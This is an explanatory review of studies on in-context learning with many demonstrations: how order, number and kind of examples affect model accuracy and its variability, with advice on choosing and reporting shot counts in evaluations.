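Chung and colleagues compared classification tasks, including Banking77 and TREC, with reasoning problems from three datasets. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems. MATH, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 competition problems with step-by-step solutions. DetectiveQA contains questions about detective novels, along with the relevant evidence from the story. A worked geometry problem can be about 30 times as long as a Banking77 example, so the researchers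 stopped at 128 demonstrations.

Researchers tested eight models. Four answer directly (two Llama and two Qwen2.5 models), and four have a thinking mode, in which the model writes out extended reasoning before its answer (Qwen3 8B and 14B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1). For Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen3 14B, the standard deviation over five random orders of one demonstration set stayed low on classification tasks but rose with the number of demonstrations on reasoning tasks.

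They then drew a new demonstration set and repeated the measurement on number theory and geometry problems from MATH. The table shows the average accuracy (%) ± the standard deviation across the five orders. The demonstrations use the solutions that came with the dataset, labeled "Origin" in the paper.

| Model and task | 16 shots | 32 shots | 64 shots | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 86.33 ± 0.86 | 88.07 ± 0.34 | 88.85 ± 0.80 | 91.19 ± 0.76 (128 shots) |
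| Qwen3 8B, number theory | 83.48 ± 0.81 | 85.19 ± 0.51 | 88.04 ± 0.84 | 86.93 ± 1.42 (128 shots) |
| Qwen2.5 14B, geometry | 58.37 ± 0.83 | 59.00 ± 0.91 | 57.70 ± 1.13 | 57.41 ± 1.58 (90 shots) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 23.55 ± 3.58 | 22.21 ± 8.08 | 25.97 ± 6.42 | 32.78 ± 6.29 (90 shots) |

The standard deviation nearly doubled from the shortest prompts to the longest for three of the models. It stayed about the same for Qwen3 14B, one of the two models on which the original finding was based.

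### Is the rise larger than chance?

The standard F-test divides one variance by the other. With five runs on each side, the ratio must exceed about 6.4 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, according to NIST's *Upper Critical Values of the F Distribution*. A one-sided test suits a prediction that the spread will rise. The ratios are 3.6 for Qwen2.5 14B and 3.1 for both Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. All three are below 4.1, the threshold at the 10% level.

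Other pairs of shot counts can show a larger change in variance, and the change can go in either direction. Qwen3 8B's variance rose by a factor of 7.8 between 32 and 128 demonstrations, while Qwen3 14B's fell by a factor of about 6.4 between 16 and 32.

With so few runs, that doesn't show that the spread is constant. Trends fitted to all four shot counts for each model, then averaged across the four models, show the standard deviation rising by about 19% with each doubling of the prompt (95% interval roughly −2% to +44%). On these four rows alone, the claim would look plausible but unproven.

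The same appendix has six more rows for solutions that language models wrote. Chung and colleagues had each model attempt the training problems ten times. The "First" column uses the first attempt, whether or not it was right, and the "Wrong" column uses only attempts with wrong final answers. In another table, "Stronger LLM" means that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the solutions for a smaller model, and "Self-generated" repeats the results for the smaller model's own solutions.

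| Model and task | Who wrote the solutions | Spread at 16 shots | Spread in longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | the same model | 1.28 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 8B, number theory | the same model | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B, number theory | Qwen3 14B | 0.61 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, geometry | the same model (wrong answers) | 1.19 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | the same model (wrong answers) | 0.72 | 1.16 |
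| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | Qwen2.5 14B | 2.05 | 0.52 |

The spread fell in four of these six rows. Across all ten rows in the two tables, it rose in five and fell in five. Two changes exceed even the stricter threshold for a change in either direction, a variance ratio of 9.6 in the University of Illinois' *F Table*. One is a rise from 0.61 to 2.01 (a variance ratio of 10.9), and the other is a fall from 2.05 to 0.52 (15.5). Even these are uncertain, because the F-test assumes that scores follow a bell curve. *Bonetts Method Two Variances*, a technical paper from the statistics company Minitab, describes the test as too sensitive to that assumption for most practical uses.

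The average trend across all ten rows is a rise of about 3% per doubling (interval −9% to +17%). This is consistent with no change, but not with the 29% fall per doubling expected from the σ/√k formula. These data therefore give little support to the claim that order matters more as prompts grow, and no support to the idea that its effect averages out.

One reason the spread didn't fall may be that much of it came from random sampling rather than order. Chung and colleagues used each provider's default settings, and Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 for Qwen3's thinking mode and warns against always choosing the most likely token, so repeated runs of the same prompt would also differ. The reported accuracies imply a test of 540 number theory problems. If about 7% of the answers randomly changed between right and wrong from one run to the next, the standard deviation would be 0.8 points.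 Qwen3 14B's whole spread could be noise of this kind, which extra demonstrations wouldn't necessarily reduce.

Independent decoding noise can't explain the spread for Llama 3.1 8B on geometry. With about 480 problems and an accuracy of 20–35%, it could add only about 2 points, but the measured spread with the dataset's solutions was 3.6 to 8.1 points, so order clearly mattered. The source of the solutions affected the spread far more than their number did. When Llama's own wrong solutions replaced the dataset's correct ones, the spread was four to seven times smaller at every shot count, and average accuracy was higher.

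These results cover only the effect of order. On Li and colleagues' tasks with written solutions, the choice of examples mattered more than their order, so two people who choose their own worked examples could see larger differences than these.

### Gains for models that think

Average accuracy depended heavily on the type of model. Qwen3 14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.18% with 16 demonstrations to 73.07% with 128, while its thinking text became 24% shorter. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 also improved on maths as the prompt grew. Models without a thinking mode were unstable or lost accuracy. These included Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, so small size doesn't explain the failure.

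The pattern has exceptions even for thinking models. Qwen3 14B's geometry score was still 65.14% at 64 demonstrations, so the entire gain came from the last doubling. Its accuracy on DetectiveQA fell from 75.97% to 72.73%, but the test has only about 154 questions, so the drop amounts to five questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained about 5 points on DetectiveQA but nothing on geometry.

Chung and colleagues argue that thinking lets a model use the extra demonstrations, because turning it off at 128 demonstrations lowered Qwen3 14B's geometry score to 65.76%. But thinking tends to help with maths regardless of the prompt. Testing both modes at 16 demonstrations too would show whether the benefit of extra demonstrations disappears without thinking or accuracy is just lower at both counts.

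### Demonstrations as a course of lessons

To explain why order matters, Chung and colleagues compare a long prompt to a textbook. They accept the lookup explanation for classification, but argue that on reasoning tasks the model must learn a method from the demonstrations, so it does better when each one is understandable and follows smoothly from the one before.

Their experiment with similar examples supports the first part of this account. For each query, they chose the training questions whose embeddings were closest to it, or furthest from it. Close matches helped on Banking77, but on geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA they did worse than the most dissimilar questions or the unselected set. One geometry query involves finding a length in a right triangle split by an altitude, which calls for areas or similar triangles. The retrieved example looks similar because it also involves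 right triangles and an unknown length, but its method doesn't transfer because it relies on the fixed side ratio of a triangle with a 60-degree angle.

The evidence that models learn the procedures themselves is weaker. Chung and colleagues kept every geometry question and final answer in the prompt but replaced all the worked solutions with a copy of the first one. This made almost no difference at 16 demonstrations. At 128, it lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 1.25 points and Qwen3 14B's by 2.51 points, which they describe as clear drops. These drops amount to only six and twelve questions out of 479, about as much as reordering can change. With the copied solutions, Qwen3 8B still gained 8.1 points between 16 and 128 demonstrations, compared with 9.4 points with the real ones. Much of this model's gain from a long prompt must come from something other than the worked steps, perhaps the questions,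 the answers or the format.

### Ordering by smoothness

If demonstrations are lessons, a good order should avoid abrupt changes of topic or method. Chung and colleagues turn this idea into geometry. They convert each demonstration (question, working and answer) into an embedding, so that an ordered prompt traces a path from point to point. If eᵢ is the embedding of demonstration i, and vᵢ = eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁ is the step that leads to it, the turn at that point is

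θᵢ = arccos( vᵢ · vᵢ₊₁ / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vᵢ₊₁‖) )

The angle is zero when the path continues straight and 180 degrees when it doubles back. The total curvature is the sum of these angles, and a smaller total means a smoother path.

Across random orders of 128 demonstrations, paths with lower curvature tended to have higher accuracy. The correlation between curvature and accuracy was −0.55 overall and ranged from −0.47 to −0.63 across three kinds of maths problem. This suggests a link, but if each task contributed only the five orders from the earlier experiment, a correlation would need a magnitude of about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

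Chung and colleagues also use curvature to explain why the spread should grow, since a longer random order has more chances for a sharp turn, but it also has more chances for gentle ones. A prompt with 16 demonstrations has 14 turns and one with 128 has 126, so the average turn varies less between random orders of the longer prompt. The spread would therefore shrink if accuracy depended on the average turn, and grow only if it depended on the total. Comparing orders at a single prompt length can't show which it depends on.

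Their ordering method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, looks for a short, smooth path through all the demonstrations. Trying every order is impossible, so the method treats the task like the travelling salesman problem of finding a short route through many cities:

1. Assign each possible step a cost that adds the distance between demonstrations to a penalty for turning sharply.
2. Build a path by repeatedly moving to the cheapest remaining neighbour.
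3. Reverse stretches of the path wherever that lowers the cost.

This takes under a minute on an ordinary processor for up to 128 demonstrations and doesn't require running the language model. It also avoids a limitation of methods such as Lu and colleagues', which score orders by the model's predicted labels. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that such scores are undefined for open-ended answers, which have no fixed list of labels. Other approaches, such as the simple-to-complex ranking that *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) describes, also don't need such a list.

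The smooth order's largest gain over the original order was 5.42 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 demonstrations (from 75.37% to 80.79%). The average gain over 24 combinations of model, task and shot count was 1.6 points, and the smooth order won in 18, tied in one and lost in five. Replacing the embedding model reduced the 5.42-point gain to 1.46, although the average over all 24 stayed at about 1.5. Some of the gain may reflect an unlucky original order, because the comparison uses a single original order rather than the average of many orders.

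A fairer test of smoothness compares two deliberate orders of the same demonstrations. Both kept similar demonstrations close together, but one favoured gentle turns and the other sharp ones. The smooth order was more accurate in all 16 comparisons, by 2.7 points on average. This is the best evidence in the paper that order affects accuracy on reasoning tasks. It also counts against the claim that the effect grows with more demonstrations, since the average advantage was 4.1 points with 16 demonstrations, 2.7 with 32, 2.4 with 64 and 1.8 with 128. The two orders may differ less in smoothness when the prompt is longer, so the decline doesn't prove that the models became less sensitive to order.

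Order also affects accuracy in long prompts that don't contain worked solutions. *Hierarchical Demonstration Order Optimization for Many-shot In-Context Learning* (NeurIPS 2025) found that accuracy still varied significantly with order in prompts of more than about 50 demonstrations, on tasks that included text classification and question answering. This is evidence that the instability persists in long prompts, but not that it grows.

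## When more examples lower average accuracy

Accuracy can have a narrow spread and a low average, so a study that reports only the spread can make a poor shot count look good.

### Steadier but worse

The clearest case comes from Zhao and colleagues' 2021 experiments with GPT-3 2.7B on the film reviews of SST-2. Going from one demonstration to eight lowered average accuracy from 67.3% to 54.0%, close to chance, and reduced the standard deviation across five demonstration sets from 7.9 points to 4.3. A one-shot prompt one standard deviation below average would score 59.4%, slightly more than the 58.3% for an eight-shot prompt one standard deviation above average.

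The drop in average accuracy is better established than the drop in variance. The average fell by 13.3 points, more than three times the standard error. The variance shrank by a factor of 3.4, but with five runs on each side, an F-test requires a factor of 6.4 for significance. The safest reading is that the prompts got worse, with no clear change in variance.

The same prompts give very different results after contextual calibration, which removes the model's bias towards one label. The table shows average accuracy (%) ± standard deviation.

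| | 0 shots | 1 shot | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 57.2 | 67.3 ± 7.9 | 59.1 ± 10.2 | 54.0 ± 4.3 |
| With calibration | 71.4 | 79.1 ± 8.3 | 79.9 ± 7.8 | 82.0 ± 5.5 |

With calibration, accuracy rose slightly as the prompt grew, so the extra demonstrations did not make the model worse at telling positive reviews from negative ones. They probably pushed it towards giving most reviews the same label. That would also explain the small spread in accuracy, since scores near chance barely vary.

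Between one and eight demonstrations, the spread narrowed in 15 of the 22 combinations of task and model, but average accuracy also fell in four of those 15. One of the four falls is negligible. The other three are the film-review case, question classification with the 175-billion-parameter model (57.7% to 45.6%) and picking out airlines with the 13-billion-parameter model (69.6% to 63.4%). In the airline case, the standard deviation fell from 17.4 points to 4.6, which would look like a large improvement if you looked only at the spread.

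### One example worse than none

On DBPedia, a single demonstration lowered GPT-3 2.7B's average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to majority label bias. DBPedia has 14 topics, so a model that always repeated the one label in the prompt would score about 7%, and GPT-3 must have repeated it only some of the time.

The paper's table shows five drops in accuracy from zero shots to one, all for the 2.7-billion-parameter model, on AGNews, TREC, CB, DBPedia and MIT Director. Calibration removed the drops on DBPedia and MIT Director and shrank those on AGNews (from 11.7 points to 3.6) and TREC (from 6.7 to 2.0). The drop on CB grew from 10.8 points to 17.0, though that test has only 56 questions. The paper's text instead lists four drops, on TREC, AGNews, DBPedia and SST-2, and says calibration removed three of them. In the table, SST-2 accuracy rose with the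 first demonstration.

None of the larger GPT-3 models lost accuracy when given the first demonstration. The small one did, but by eight demonstrations it had passed its zero-shot score on three of the five tasks and was within two points of it on the other two.

More recent small models can fail in the same way. Dikaios and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on three natural language inference datasets, where the model judges whether one text supports another. They drew ten sets of 15 demonstrations and put up to 15 in each prompt. On MNLI, which has three labels, Phi-4-mini gave every query the same label after one demonstration. Its accuracy stayed low up to five demonstrations and varied widely between sets at eight. With more, it matched the best of the five models at about 81%, so a test that stopped at five would have made demonstrations seem harmful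 to this model.

The label of a lone demonstration also mattered. On QNLI, where the two labels are "Entailment" and "Not Entailment", Llama 3.1 8B did best with a single "Entailment" example. Apart from that prompt, its score only fell as Dikaios and colleagues added demonstrations. With no demonstrations, its share of "Entailment" answers was off by 24 percentage points. One "Entailment" example cut the error to 14 points, while one "Not Entailment" example left it at 24. Part of the gain from the "Entailment" example therefore probably came from offsetting a bias the model already had, which a larger, mixed set of examples would not necessarily do.

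### Past the peak

In other cases accuracy rises at first and falls later. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) call this over-prompting in *The Few-shot Dilemma*. They gave seven models between 0 and 160 labelled software requirements, which are sentences stating what a program must do, and had them classify new ones as functional (what the software does) or non-functional (qualities such as speed or security). In the main experiments, they chose the examples most similar to each query by TF-IDF, which gives more weight to shared words that are rare in the collection.

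On PURE, the larger of the paper's two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B peaked at roughly 5 to 20 examples, then gradually declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start, and Mistral 7B kept improving. The score was F1 rather than plain accuracy, and the paper plots the declines but doesn't give their size in numbers. Each point on the curves seems to come from a single split of the data, so a small dip in one curve could be noise, but noise is less likely to explain declines in four models on the same test.

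Part of the decline may come from the selection method. A prompt with the 160 most similar examples contains the best 10 plus 150 progressively less relevant ones. The curves therefore combine the effects of longer prompts and less relevant examples, and only random selection would separate the two. Tang and colleagues tested random selection, but mainly to compare peak scores. Random selection did worse than TF-IDF for every model except Llama 3.2 3B, which with more than 20 examples either guessed or labeled every requirement functional.

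The task also changed which models declined. On PROMISE, the smaller dataset, Tang and colleagues also asked the models to sort requirements into 12 classes. The performance of the two Llama models and Gemma 3 fell sharply as examples were added, but the GPT models did not drop much, and DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably between 120 and 160 examples. When Tang and colleagues relabelled the data to match the latest version of the international standard for software quality, which left nine classes, every model peaked with fewer examples. They suggest that the new labels were closer to what the models had learned in training, so the examples had less to teach. The smaller number of classes could also explain the earlier peaks.

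The number of demonstrations that gives the highest accuracy varies by model, even within one kind of task. Dikaios and colleagues tested 15 pairings of model and dataset, and zero-shot prompts were never best. The best prompt had one demonstration in four pairings, two to eight in another four, and 10 or 15 in the remaining seven. On all three datasets, Gemma 2 9B did best with 10 or 15 demonstrations and Llama 3.1 8B did best with one. Sometimes the second-best setting used very few examples and was only marginally worse. Accuracy also sometimes falls after many demonstrations in much longer classification prompts, including some in the Google DeepMind comparison of selection methods and in Upasani and colleagues' tests.

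### Long examples

The number of examples is a poor guide to prompt length, because a worked solution to a competition problem can take thousands of tokens. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, mainly studied methods by which a model writes its own instructions from past attempts, but they also tested worked examples on 200 problems from the MATH dataset. The examples greatly lowered accuracy for one model, Ministral 3 8B. The ± figures show the variation over five runs.

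| Examples in the prompt | Average prompt length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Responses that gave a demonstration's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5 ± 1.1 | – |
| Three, chosen at random | 3,859 | 68.1 ± 2.4 | 15.1% |
| One, retrieved by similarity | 3,807 | 68.5 | 14.9% |
| Three, retrieved by similarity | 11,112 | 26.5 ± 4.2 | 64.3% |

The retrieved examples were longer because they came from problems the model solved only some of the time, which tend to be hard. One retrieved example was about as long as three random ones and lowered accuracy by about as much. Here average accuracy fell and the variation grew, the reverse of the GPT-3 film-review case.

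The last column points to a specific failure, in which the model gives the answer to a worked example instead of the query. With three retrieved examples, 73.5% of responses were wrong, and nearly nine in ten of those made this mistake. Among responses without this mistake, accuracy was about 74%, compared with about 80% for the two shorter prompts, so the model could still solve most of the problems. Separating the examples from the query more clearly might recover much of the lost accuracy.

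Whether the examples hurt accuracy also depended on the model. With three random worked examples, Gemma 4 E4B improved on the same test from 67.7% to 77.9%, while Qwen3 8B fell from 83.2% to 79.8%. Gemma often failed to put its final answer in the required box, and examples can plausibly correct that fault by teaching the format, without improving the model's mathematics.

To separate the effect of prompt length from that of demonstration quality, Zhang and colleagues built 318 pairs of problems, each consisting of a test problem and a paraphrase with the same solution method. The paraphrase served as an ideal demonstration, and on its own it helped a great deal. They then lengthened the prompt by either repeating the ideal demonstration or adding unrelated ones. With both methods, accuracy rose at first, then fell below the score with no examples. Because the repeated text was always relevant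 and correct, they concluded that length alone can cause the loss. However, prompts with many copies of one problem are unusual, and the repetition itself may have lowered accuracy. Prompts of 11,000 tokens also cannot be too long in general, since accuracy was still improving with the classification prompts of up to 80,000 tokens described earlier.

A study of reading difficulty shows how length can matter for some datasets and not others. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, Thieffry and Martinc (2026) asked five open models to assign texts to school grades or similar levels, with up to three labelled texts per level in the prompt. They used Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking, to measure how well the models ranked the texts. The table adds a rough estimate of the total example text in the largest prompts, calculated as the median text length times the number of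 examples.

| Corpus | Levels | Median text (characters) | Example text at three per level (characters) | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsela | 11 | 4,298 | about 142,000 | fell at every step, from 0.797 to 0.751 |
| Učbeniki (Slovene textbooks) | 13 | 1,643 | about 64,000 | peaked at one per level |
| OneStopEnglish | 3 | 4,337 | about 39,000 | peaked at one per level |
| WeeBit | 5 | 873 | about 13,000 | rose at every step, from 0.553 to 0.642 |

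Thieffry and Martinc link the contrast between Newsela and WeeBit to document length. The total amount of example text fits the results better, since the OneStopEnglish texts are as long as Newsela's but there were far fewer. Some of the fall on Newsela may also come from missing text. When a prompt was too long, the software cut the text the model had to judge. This happened in at least one prompt for 25.2% of the Newsela texts and for none of the WeeBit texts.

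The decline also depends on the measure. As examples were added, the models placed a larger share of texts at exactly the right level on every corpus, and their F1 scores also rose. More examples made the models better at using the scale but, on Newsela, worse at putting texts in order. The extra examples would therefore help someone who needs grade labels rather than a ranking.

Thieffry and Martinc also found that the first example per level raised the rank correlation by 0.080 when models answered directly, but by only 0.016 when they used a built-in reasoning mode. On the other measures, the gain was only about 1.3 times as large for direct answers as for reasoning.

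They also ran the same configuration twice on the same 567 OneStopEnglish texts, at temperature 0 but on different hardware and with different context lengths, which provided an unplanned test of stability. The two runs gave different answers on 11.3% of the texts with no examples and on 23.1% with one example per level, and the rank correlation moved by 0.049 and 0.122 respectively. One pair of runs is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the first example made individual answers steadier. These shifts in correlation are as large as the whole decline on Newsela, although that decline is an average over many models and settings and should be less noisy.

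### Correct examples that mislead

Extra examples can also hurt when all of them are correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) kept the number of film-review demonstrations at 32, but rewrote some of the reviews to flip the sentiment and updated the labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (positive) became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (negative). The test reviews stayed the same.

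The table shows the average accuracy (%) over 100 random selections, with the standard deviation.

| Model | No examples | 32 original | Half rewritten | All rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 ± 0.2 | 95.0 ± 3.7 | 56.9 ± 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 ± 2.7 | 96.6 ± 3.5 | 66.0 ± 12.2 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 99.1 ± 0.8 | 83.2 ± 4.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 99.9 ± 0.3 |

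The paper's main text gives the two Llama models' zero-shot scores as their scores with original examples, so the figures here come from its full results. Most models had almost no room to improve. The accuracies move in steps of about 0.9 points, which implies a test of only about 110 reviews, but the drops in accuracy are much too large to be noise.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the result to a change in what the examples imply about the task. A model that sees many reviews in which a negation reverses the sentiment may treat reversal as part of the rule and apply it to ordinary reviews. To test whether the edits had merely distracted the models, the researchers replaced the reviews with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east." With every review replaced, Llama 2 7B still scored 85.6% and Llama 3.1 8B 95.1%.

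Because the shot count never changed, this result bears on where additional examples come from, not on whether 32 is too many. Accuracy hardly changed for the largest models in the newer families, and Llama 3.1 70B stayed at 100%. But filling a long prompt for a small model with examples from another source, or with ones that a model has rewritten, risks lowering accuracy even if every label is right. The spread gives some warning, since it grew sharply for both Llama models as the share of rewritten reviews increased.

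### Where accuracy keeps rising

The best recent example of lasting gains is a task that a model can't know in advance. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic in simple sums from a grade-school maths dataset. In one version a plus sign means multiplication, in another the digits of every number are reversed, and in a third a constant is added to each result. The model had to infer the rule from solved examples in the prompt. The experiment used nine kinds of rule and five sets of 405 questions. The table gives average accuracy (%).

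| Model | 0 shots | 8 shots | 64 shots | 512 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19.7 | 42.3 | 51.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 19.0 | 29.4 | 31.7 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.9 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 |

The zero-shot score of about 20% is the share of questions whose answer is the same under normal arithmetic. From there, the larger models improved up to 512 examples, though most of the gain came early. The smallest models learned almost nothing. Llama 3 8B improved moderately, but its accuracy dropped sharply after 128 examples.

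Average accuracy rose with more examples, but the spread did not shrink. Across the ten models with results at every shot count, the standard deviation between the five question sets averaged 1.8 points with 8 examples, 1.5 with 64 and 1.6 with 512. It was also 1.5 with no examples, so most of the spread must come from the test questions, which also changed from set to set. That variation could hide a real gain in stability from adding examples.

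This task differs from the studies where accuracy fell most clearly in how much the model had to learn from the examples. A model that has never seen the rule can only get it from the prompt. The same is partly true of a dataset with 77 customer intents, where accuracy rose over hundreds of examples. But a capable model already knows what a positive review is, so further examples can add little except bias. Qiu and colleagues' results on hard logic puzzles with eight unaltered examples fit this pattern. Four models that scored below 60% without examples gained 5 to 18 points. Of the three that started above 70%, one gained 5 points and two lost 1 to 2 points.

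The examples also differ in length. The altered sums are so short that 512 of them may take up less space than a few of the competition solutions that lowered Ministral's accuracy. Accuracy losses on reasoning tasks, including those of the non-thinking models in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, also tend to occur with long examples. But these tasks are harder too, and apart from the repeated-paraphrase test, none of these studies varied the length of the examples while keeping their content the same.

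Model size separates the two groups less clearly. The steepest drops in accuracy were in models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and the largest models in each family were usually the least likely to lose accuracy. But in Tang and colleagues' test on PURE, Mistral 7B kept improving while GPT-4o declined. In O'Brien and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5 72B scored 51.3% with 512 examples, below the 32-billion-parameter version.

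## Choosing and reporting the number of examples in an evaluation

Adding examples to the prompt made accuracy less variable for some models and tasks but not for others, so an evaluator can't assume that a large number of examples will give a stable score. It is safer to measure how much accuracy varies on the model and task being evaluated. For a classification task with short examples, this takes a few tens of thousands of model calls.

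### A test of the shot count

1. Split the labelled data into a demonstration pool, a tuning set and a final test set, with no example in more than one.
2. Score the model with no demonstrations.
3. Pick several shot counts, each a few times larger than the last, such as 4, 16, 64 and 256.
4. At each shot count, draw about 15 demonstration sets independently, balance their labels and put each set in its own random order.
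5. Run every prompt on the same queries, and give every model the same prompts.
6. Report the mean accuracy, the standard deviation across prompts and the worst prompt.

Comparing against the zero-shot score shows whether demonstrations help at all. Repeated zero-shot runs are also an easy way to measure decoding noise, because they have no demonstrations to vary. The noise may change as the prompt grows, so repeating one prompt at each of the other shot counts is useful too.

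Testing widely spaced shot counts matters because the effect of a small increase is undetectable. Under simple averaging, going from 8 to 10 demonstrations would cut the spread in accuracy by only 11%, while going from 4 to 16 would halve it.

The evaluator should draw a new set of examples at each shot count. If the 16-example prompt is built by adding to the 4-example one, a single misleading example can affect every point on the curve. The pool of examples should also be large, because overlap between sets lowers the measured spread. Under simple averaging, the reduction is about 5% when the pool is ten times the size of the longest prompt.

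Everything else about the prompt should stay fixed, because a change in what the test measures could otherwise be mistaken for sensitivity to the demonstrations. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats prompts as interchangeable only if they share the same task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method.

An evaluator uses the tuning set to choose a shot count and the final test set to score it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by a group of government bodies, calls tuning on the final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in getting the best out of a model. If an evaluator tries one prompt at each of five equally good shot counts, and accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts, the winner will look about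 2.3 points better than it is, on average. Averaging over 15 prompts at each shot count reduces this error to about 0.6 points.

The guide suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, but adds that the absolute numbers matter more. If a quarter of 300 labelled items were kept for the final score, a model with 80% accuracy would have a standard error of 4.6 points on those 75 items. An evaluator with that little data should probably choose a shot count in advance and keep most of the items for the final score.

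### A worked budget

None of the sources includes this budget. It uses standard formulas and assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed.

Simple averaging predicts that the standard deviation halves from each shot count to the next, so the aim is to detect a fourfold drop in variance. With 15 prompts at each of two shot counts, a one-sided F-test at the 5% level detects a drop if the measured variance at the lower shot count is at least about 2.5 times that at the higher one. If the true ratio is 4, this happens about 80% of the time. A two-sided test, which can also detect a rise in variance, needs 18 or 19 prompts per shot count to do as well.

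The table assumes 500 queries and 50 tokens per demonstration.

| Shot count | Calls | Demonstration tokens without caching | Demonstration tokens with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7,500 | 1.5 million | 3,000 |
| 16 | 7,500 | 6 million | 12,000 |
| 64 | 7,500 | 24 million | 48,000 |
| 256 | 7,500 | 96 million | 192,000 |
| Total | 30,000 | 127.5 million | 255,000 |

With caching, the server processes the demonstrations once, stores the result and reuses it for every prompt that begins with the same text. The model must still read the stored result for each query, and a provider may charge for that. The table also leaves out the queries and answers. At 50 tokens each, the queries would add 1.5 million tokens.

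The longest prompts account for three quarters of the uncached tokens, so it makes sense to run them last. But all four shot counts together provide much more evidence than any two. A trend fitted across all four would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in the spread each time the number of examples quadruples. Simple averaging predicts a much larger fall of 50%, so a flat fitted trend would let the evaluator rule it out with some confidence.

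This design measures the total spread in scores between people who each build their own prompt. To find how much of that spread comes from the order of the examples, the evaluator can run each set in a second random order. Half the squared difference between a set's two scores, averaged over the 15 sets, estimates the variance due to order (plus any decoding noise). This doubles the number of calls, and a reordered prompt can't reuse the cache.

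Worked solutions use far more tokens because they can be about 30 times as long. At 1,500 tokens per demonstration, the same test would need 3.8 billion uncached tokens, and each 256-shot prompt would contain 384,000. Stopping at 64 demonstrations and caching them would reduce the total to 1.9 million, although a thinking model's long answers would then account for most of the cost.

### Mean, spread and worst case

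The International Network's guide recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk. The test above produces both measures without extra work.

The worst score means little without the number of prompts tried. For normally distributed scores, the worst of 5 prompts is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 15 is 1.7 below. An evaluator who tries more prompts will, on average, report a lower worst score for the same model. Whatever the shape of the distribution, a new random prompt has a 1 in 16 chance of scoring below the worst of 15 earlier ones.

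The report should also give an interval for the standard deviation. With 15 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate. A complete result, with invented numbers, might read: "64 demonstrations, 15 random balanced sets, 500 queries: mean accuracy 82.1%, standard deviation 1.8 points (95% interval 1.3 to 2.8), worst prompt 78.6%." If the application depends on individual answers, the report should add the average flip rate between pairs of prompts.

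### Comparing models

Two models should answer the same queries, because some queries are harder than others for both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this as a free gain in precision. The variance of the difference between models A and B is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

so the more their successes coincide, the smaller the noise. For example, if two models each score 80% on separate sets of 500 queries, the difference has a standard error of 2.5 points. If they answer the same 500 queries and only one of them is right on 10% of these, the standard error is 1.4 points.

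Sharing a prompt doesn't work as reliably, because different models can score best with different demonstrations. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, compared seven open models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. As they varied the demonstrations, option labels and task descriptions, Qwen2.5 7B ranked anywhere from first to sixth. Across demonstration sets, the scores of some pairs of models were negatively correlated, so a prompt that raised one model's score tended to lower the other's. Comparing such a pair on one shared prompt is noisier than giving each model a separate prompt. Evaluators should therefore compare models over many shared prompts instead of one.

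They also ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 eight times on each of three benchmarks, with different demonstrations each time. The best and worst runs differed by 7 to 12 points, and the standard deviation was 2 to 4. The difference between the best and worst run was statistically significant in every case, but picking out the extremes before testing them makes significance too easy to reach. Two of the benchmarks had only 100 queries, so random changes in correctness on just 18% of them between runs would produce a standard deviation of 3 points.

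Their remedy is to draw new demonstrations for every query, so that the effects of good and bad sets mostly cancel within a single run. This brought the standard deviation of the average score down to 2 points in about 3 runs instead of 6.5, though some of the difference came from varying more features of the prompt at once.

The method suits ranking models but not testing whether extra demonstrations stabilize accuracy, because it averages away the differences between prompts that such a test needs to measure. Someone who deploys one fixed prompt will still face those differences. The method also rules out caching, so the budget above would return to 127.5 million tokens.

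If the question is how well each model can perform, each may need its own prompt and shot count rather than a shared one, chosen on the tuning set with the same effort. The International Network's guide points out that testing a model with a prompt that works badly for it reveals little about what the model can do. The scoring should still be identical across models.

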